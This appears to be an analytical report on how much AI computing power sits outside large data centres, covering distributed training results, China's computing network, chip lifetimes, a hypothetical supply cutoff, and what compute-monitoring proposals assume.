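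Google's latest results are better than the rule of thumb predicts. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), once in the ordinary way and once across eight separate groups of chips. The two versions averaged 70.1% and 69.8% on text benchmarks, a difference that could be noise. Benchmark averages may be too coarse to reveal a 1.5-fold loss of training computation, so the results don't necessarily contradict the earlier experiments.

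Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, which it says existing internet connections between data centres can provide. This is the published test closest to pooling a hyperscaler's scattered chips, but DeepSeek-V3 has more than 50 times as many parameters as this model.

### Mixed chips and busy chips

Failures often interrupt large training runs even within a single cluster. Meta's run for the largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. Operators of a single cluster keep spare machines and save the model often so they can restart quickly. *Agora* argues that this approach fails over the internet, where participants have different chips and can leave at any time.

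In Google's new method, each group of chips sends its changes to a central program when it is ready, and the program combines whatever has arrived without waiting for every group. Douillard and colleagues tested it on a mixture of two kinds of TPU. The groups' speeds differed by 18%, and the researchers then added further random differences. When the program waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it needed only one group but allowed a short grace period for others, they did useful work 100% of the time, and the model scored about as well. Without the grace period, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%.

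The method also helps with large numbers of chips. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year on average, an ordinary job that could continue with fewer chips did useful work 40% of the time. Splitting it into 16 groups raised that to 86%. The actual training runs used roughly a thousand chips.

Most chips in the remainder probably already have work, such as serving users of finished models or running search and advertising. A developer could borrow them when demand is low. Douillard and colleagues simulated this with a training job that had four groups of chips all the time and up to 12 more groups for part of it, as if some chips were free only at night. The extra chips cut training time by 38%, out of a possible 50%. Ordinary training saved only 20%, and with fewer extra chips it was slower than with none, because each change in size forced the whole job to reorganise.

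These experiments used a 2-billion-parameter model, far smaller than frontier models, and involved one company that controls all the chips, software and scheduling. The number of chips free at any time is unknown. Epoch AI thinks a significant part of the world's AI computing power could be idle for long periods, but gives no measurement.

### Many owners

Pooling chips from independent owners adds problems of payment and trust. An owner might send useless results to collect a reward, or leave partway through the run. Under DiLoCo, every participant also has a complete copy of the model, so a company that wants to keep its model secret can't use strangers' machines.

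The best-documented large run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed over the run, with at most 20 in each round. In each round, participants computed on their own chips for 20 minutes and spent an average of 70 seconds on everything else, including exchanging data. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, with links limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads.

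Participants exchanged data only every 30 steps and compressed it more than 146-fold, which together cut traffic more than 4,000-fold compared with full exchanges after every step. For comparison, INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, used up to 112 H100s and kept them computing 82.1% of the time.

A checking program tested each submission on sample data and rewarded the useful ones. On average, 24.4 participants submitted results in each round and 16.9 had theirs included, so about 30% of submissions went unused. The organisers kept more participants than they needed so others could replace anyone who left. The 94.5% figure doesn't include this loss.

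The next table compares Covenant-72B with two other internet runs and two models trained in ordinary clusters. It estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per token, a common approximation. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Training | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Operations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
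| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 × 10^23 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is a big improvement on the earlier internet runs, and on this exam it matches two models trained in ordinary clusters. It did worse than both on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slow links. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and is far behind current models.

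0G Labs, a competitor, disputes the claim that Covenant-72B is the largest training run of its kind. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gb/s connections in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. It promised to publish the model and its benchmarks after training it again in public, so its claim is weaker evidence than Covenant-72B's published results.

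#### The distance to frontier runs

Covenant-72B's 20 participants had about 160 B200s at a time, or 400 H100e. Its training network achieved about 9 × 10^17 operations per second. Colossus 2 would be almost 1,000 times faster if it achieved 30% of its peak, the proportion Epoch AI assumed for Fairwater Atlanta. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest earlier internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than Grok 4, a frontier model of that year, and Covenant-72B used a similar amount to those runs.

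Epoch AI thinks owners limit pooling more than bandwidth does. It calculates that with better compression, and with communication overlapping computation, INTELLECT-1's network links could have supported a run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly 250 times more computation than the actual run used, and about the scale of GPT-4. But the developers would also have needed far more chips, and larger groups in each location.

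Other networks give some idea of how many owners might join. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day run would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth around $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site. Bitcoin miners earn money, so the comparison only holds if AI training also pays its participants. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could grow 30 to 3,000 times in the coming years but probably won't reach frontier scale this decade.

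Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips better than initial training does because it needs less communication between sites. Prime Intellect used it for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts at problems used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. A pool of scattered chips could therefore do much of a model's reinforcement learning even if it couldn't do the model's initial training.

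### China's scattered data centres

China is a useful case because its government is trying to connect computing power that many local authorities and companies built separately. Official data reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics usually do, this is about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million from Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese companies' chips and smuggling. By June 2026 the total was 2.185 million petaflops, or about 2.2 million H100e by the same conversion, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

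These statistics measure capacity, not use, so the idle share can't be calculated from them. Officials and researchers do treat low use as a problem. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* reports that President Xi Jinping warned against disorderly expansion when he visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia in October 2026. On the same day, the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* published an article in which the network scientist Liu Yunjie listed poor utilisation and the location of data centres among the country's difficulties. Even if half of China's capacity had been idle at the end of 2025, the idle half would have been only about 5% of the world's operational stock.

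The government's remedy is a national computing network, for which the party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines in October. By June, more than 70 data links connected computing hubs with major regions, according to Xinhua, and a national platform was connecting the computing services of 31 provincial-level regions. The industry ministry says it can now monitor computing power across the country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

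So far the platform works mainly as a marketplace, where over 200 providers offer computing power to more than 10,000 business users. It can reduce idle time by sending jobs to data centres with free chips, but each job still runs in one place, so the largest possible job doesn't get any bigger. At the end of 2025, a trial platform for national scheduling monitored 1,129 facilities but could assign work to only 110,000 of the 1.59 million petaflops, or 7%, according to Global Times. That is roughly 110,000 H100e, less than the capacity of one building at Abilene.

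The Chinese government may spend much more. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia*, a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years and to link scattered ones into a single network by 2028. The state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres. The plan was at an early stage, and its details could change.

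Mixed hardware would complicate training across these sites. At least 80% of the new equipment would come from Chinese suppliers, mainly Huawei, and would work alongside the Nvidia chips that many data centres already have. Nine types of Chinese AI chip, including products from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, passed a government security review in May. Software written for one type usually needs substantial changes to run well on another.

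Liu proposes a faster network that he compares to high-speed rail. According to Ginger River Review, he cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 km apart was 98% as efficient as in a single-site cluster. This is the most optimistic result for distant sites, but Liu reported it in an article arguing for such a network. It also depends on high-performance links, which the small data centres would need before they could train together this way.

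## What the share implies if new chips stopped arriving

If deliveries of new accelerators had stopped in December 2026, moving every scattered chip into the sites in Epoch AI's database would have multiplied the computing power there by at most 2.2. Normal growth produces the same increase in about ten months. The owners of large sites could get a similar gain in computing power for training by switching chips from serving users to training, without moving hardware.

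### The ceiling in months of growth

If large sites hold a share s of the operational stock, the largest possible gain from gathering the rest, 1/s, is equivalent to this much normal growth:

Months = 9 × log2(1 ÷ s)

The 9 in the formula is the doubling time, in months, of the computing power sold each quarter. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's coverage estimate for 3 December 2026, to the estimates for single clusters of at least 100,000 H100e, and to Colossus 2 alone.

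| Chips counted as already together | Share of operational stock | Largest possible gain | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sites, top of interval | 79% | 1.3 times | 3 |
| Listed sites, central estimate | 46% | 2.2 times | 10 |
| Listed sites, bottom of interval | 30% | 3.3 times | 16 |
| Single clusters, high estimate | 37% | 2.7 times | 13 |
| Single clusters, middle estimate | 25% | 4.0 times | 18 |
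| Single clusters, low estimate | 12% | 8.3 times | 28 |
| Colossus 2 alone | 4% | 25 times | 42 |

The formula assumes that large sites would otherwise have grown as fast as chip sales, that no chips break or sit idle, and that combined chips work as well as they did separately. The growth rate makes little difference. The world's total chip stock tripled in 2025, doubling every 7.6 months, and at that pace the central estimate falls from ten months to eight and a half.

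The assumption of no losses matters more. Suppose the owners left the scattered 20 million H100e where they were, in 1,000 locations of 20,000 each, and linked them over long distances. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for distributed training implies that they would do the work of about 5 million H100e in one cluster. The gain would then be a factor of 1.3, or three and a half months.

Part of the gain in the single-cluster rows comes from chips already on the same campus. In the middle estimate, about 4.4 million H100e at large sites are in clusters below the threshold. Connecting them to neighbouring clusters would multiply the computing power in large clusters by about 1.5, equivalent to five months of growth. Meta did this in 2024 by laying new fibre between five adjacent data centres.

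The ratio for Colossus 2 is so much larger because it compares the stock with one site, while the 46% is a total for many sites with different owners. The world's operational stock was 34 times the largest site at the end of 2025, 29 times at the end of March 2026, 22 times in mid-June and 25 times in late November. The size of the largest site doubles every seven months, so a 25-fold increase would take 33 months at that pace.

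Nobody could gather the whole stock in one place, but a few very large sites could work together. The five largest had 4.9 million H100e in late November, 3.3 times as much as Colossus 2. That difference equals a year of growth at a rate of doubling every seven months. However, five companies own those chips. Microsoft could link its two Fairwater sites without anyone else's agreement, but together they have only 1.2 million H100e, less than Colossus 2.

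### Chips in transit, empty buildings and failures

Computing power at large sites would keep growing for a while after the last delivery. Assuming chips take one quarter to deploy, about 9 million H100e had been delivered but were not yet running in early December 2026. Installing them at the listed sites would raise computing power there from 17 to 26 million H100e, equivalent to five and a half months of growth. Those sites would then hold 57% of the stock, and moving the rest there would multiply their computing power by at most another 1.8.

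Space for the chips would be less of a problem than it is today. Epoch AI's June 2026 table includes six sites, the largest of them Meta's Hyperion, that had no running chips but were due to reach a combined 14 million H100e by spring 2028. If deliveries stopped, the sites' owners would have power and cooling for chips they could not buy. The buildings would hold fewer than 14 million H100e of existing chips, because the projections probably assume newer chips that do more computing per watt.

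Companies already seem to be shorter on chips than on buildings. In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reported that company leaders planning ahead consistently named chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck. A Broadcom executive said that TSMC was reaching its production limits.

Without such empty sites, moving the chips would be expensive. The 20 million H100e outside the database need about 18 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that buildings, land and utility connections cost $12 billion per gigawatt, so 18 GW would cost about $220 billion. That is roughly a fifth of annual AI capital spending, which was approaching $1 trillion in 2026.

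Chip failures would reduce the gain, because nobody could replace the failed chips. There is little evidence on how long accelerators last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with explanatory notes, gives their typical lifecycle as "only a few years", and Epoch AI gives a range of three to six years. The table shows how much of the December 2026 stock would be gone if every chip lasted exactly three or six years.

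| Years after the last delivery | Stock lost if chips last three years | Stock lost if chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | under 1% |
| 2 | 43% | under 1% |
| 3 | 100% | 3% |
| 4 | 100% | 15% |
| 5 | 100% | 43% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

If chips lasted three years, an owner who took two years to gather them all would end up with only 1.2 times the computing power that the large sites had at the start. If chips lasted six years, the most computing power an owner could gather would barely change for three years.

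Owners would probably run their chips longer than they do now, since they would have nothing better to replace them with. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), an H100 in the United States uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for more than $15,000 a year. At those prices, an owner would keep almost any working chip switched on.

### Reassigning chips that are already together

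The leading AI developers use less than half of the world's accelerators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them used at the end of 2025, including rented chips. For each developer, the last column of the table totals the sites of at least 100,000 H100e that the developer used at that date, as listed in the June 2026 site table.

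| Developer | Computing power used (H100e) | 90% interval | At listed sites of 100,000 H100e or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 980,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 350,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 680,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 170,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 550,000 |
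| Total | 6,127,000 | | 2,730,000 |

The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of power capacity, and an estimate based on its spending gives almost the same result. The figure for Google DeepMind depends on a guess that it uses about 46% of Google's running chips. Epoch AI considers any share from a third to two thirds plausible.

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100e, or 22% of the 16 million then running. If they had taken over the rest, their computing power would have grown to 4.5 times its size, or 3.4 times assuming a two-quarter deployment lag. Both figures exceed the 2.2 times for listed sites, because many chips at those sites belong to other companies or serve other purposes.

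At the end of 2025, the five developers were the listed users of every site of at least 100,000 H100e, though OpenAI shared two of those sites with Microsoft. Taking chips from cloud customers or advertising systems would therefore have given the developers almost no extra capacity there. They would have had to use their own chips differently or take each other's.

OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development, which includes training, and serving users. If the same split held across the listed sites in December 2026, about 8.5 million H100e there were serving users. Switching them all to research and training would double the computing power for that work. Gathering as much from outside the database would take more than 40% of the 20 million H100e there. The even split is a guess for large sites, because developers may serve users mostly from smaller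 ones. If 70% of the computing power at large sites already went to research and training, switching the rest would raise the amount for that work to only 1.4 times its current level.

Developers could also divide their computing power for research differently. Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent most of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's chips. Meta used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, although it had a cluster of more than 100,000. Using the whole cluster would have tripled the run's computing power without new hardware.

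Chips can change hands quickly if they don't have to be moved. In May 2026, Anthropic rented Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has nearly a quarter of the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Google arranged to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. If one developer took over the computing power of all five, it would have 3.5 times as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, although these chips are also spread over many sites.

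Chips are hard to reassign mainly because the revenue from serving users pays for them. OpenAI has around a billion users, and the price of renting a GPU for an hour had already risen about 30% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Without new chips, the price would probably rise further, and developers might then move chips from training to serving users. Scattered chips are no easier to reassign, since the Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that American hyperscalers lack the computing power to meet demand for their cloud services.

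### Analyses of a supply cutoff

Published work on a cutoff mostly discusses who would lose, and hardly anyone has modelled how existing chips would be used. The usual scenario is a Chinese attack on Taiwan or a blockade. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, because the West depends on Taiwan for its best chips while China is building its own industry. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) similarly argues that China could end America's lead in AI by taking the island.

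War games support the same conclusion. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players act as governments and AI companies. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized TSMC's factories mainly to gain computing power. The seizures set American and other Western companies back significantly, and sometimes helped China if it could restart production. These outcomes are weak evidence of what would happen because they reflect the players' beliefs about chips.

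*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, expresses more doubt that the United States would fall behind. It points out that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power, and that TSMC's Arizona factory and Intel's factories could keep producing. If both countries' factories stopped, the larger American chip stock might determine which country leads. The post describes its analysis as mostly speculation and calls for proper modelling.

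The sizes of the stocks support the post for the first few years. About 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, according to IFP, which would be roughly 28 million H100e in December 2026. Huawei's expected 2026 shipments come to about 1.1 million H100e if all the chips match its 910C. If Huawei then doubled its output every year, it would take until about 2030 to make as much computing power as the United States already had. American chips would be failing by then, so the lead could end sooner.

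Estimates of how long a cutoff would last differ widely. The forum post cites a report that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion that predicts world microprocessor output at "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". Computing power normally grows 4.7-fold in 20 months. Gathering every scattered chip into the listed sites would match the growth normally seen in about half that time. A 15-year shortage would outlast every chip now running, so gathering them would only delay the decline.

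*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, another forum post, starts from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and tries to estimate when its fictional American and Chinese laboratories would reach the same capabilities after an invasion of Taiwan. The result depends on the scenario's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

A war would also shrink the economies that pay for data centres. According to an estimate published by Insurance Journal (2026), output would fall in the first year by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea, where two of the three main makers of memory chips are based. The estimate does not cover computing power.

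The closest real case to a halt in chip supply is the near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. It cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, on which Taiwan and South Korea depend for electricity. In April Epoch AI judged that chip production was unlikely to stop, because TSMC's electricity bill was under 3% of its revenue in 2024 and power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its factories. Epoch AI also expected existing data centres to keep running, since most of their cost is equipment. But Iranian attacks did disrupt Amazon data centres in the Gulf, so installed chips are still vulnerable to war.

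### What monitoring proposals assume

Some researchers want governments to stop or limit the supply of chips, and for them the scattered stock is a possible loophole. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists four reasons why computing power is convenient to control: large numbers of chips are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and few companies make them. It also names untracked and distributed chips as a problem and includes "Where is the compute?" among its open questions.

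The first reason holds for the largest sites, which outsiders can find in satellite images, but it is much weaker for sites below 100 MW. Listed sites above the 2023 American executive order's threshold of about 50,000 H100e had only 31% of the world's operational stock in June 2026. A government with access to company records could find more such sites than outsiders can.

Smaller clusters can also train capable models, given enough time. The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The times are based on an assumed 30% of peak chip speed and 1,100 H100e per megawatt of IT power.

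| Cluster (H100e) | IT power (MW) | Time for a run on the scale of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45 | 6 days |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.09 | 8 years |

A limit meant to prevent runs of that size would therefore have to cover clusters of about 1,000 H100e, which use less than 1 MW and look like any other computer room from outside. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for 660 such clusters. Runs at the scale of today's frontier models are much larger, and a threshold of tens of thousands of H100e would catch most of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that better algorithms may reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI, so governments might have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

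The draft treaty focuses on new chips. Its notes suggest monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory and processor chips, the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, and key inputs such as the most advanced lithography machines. They describe this supply chain as narrow and hard to copy in secret, though China's own industry is a partial exception. The draft treats factories as a greater concern than chips already sold, because a country could join the agreement, build up its chip industry and then withdraw.

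That reasoning depends on chips wearing out quickly. If they last three years, the stock outside large sites would be gone three years after production stopped. But if they last six years, more than half of today's computing power would still work after five years, and a treaty that controlled only factories would not cover it.
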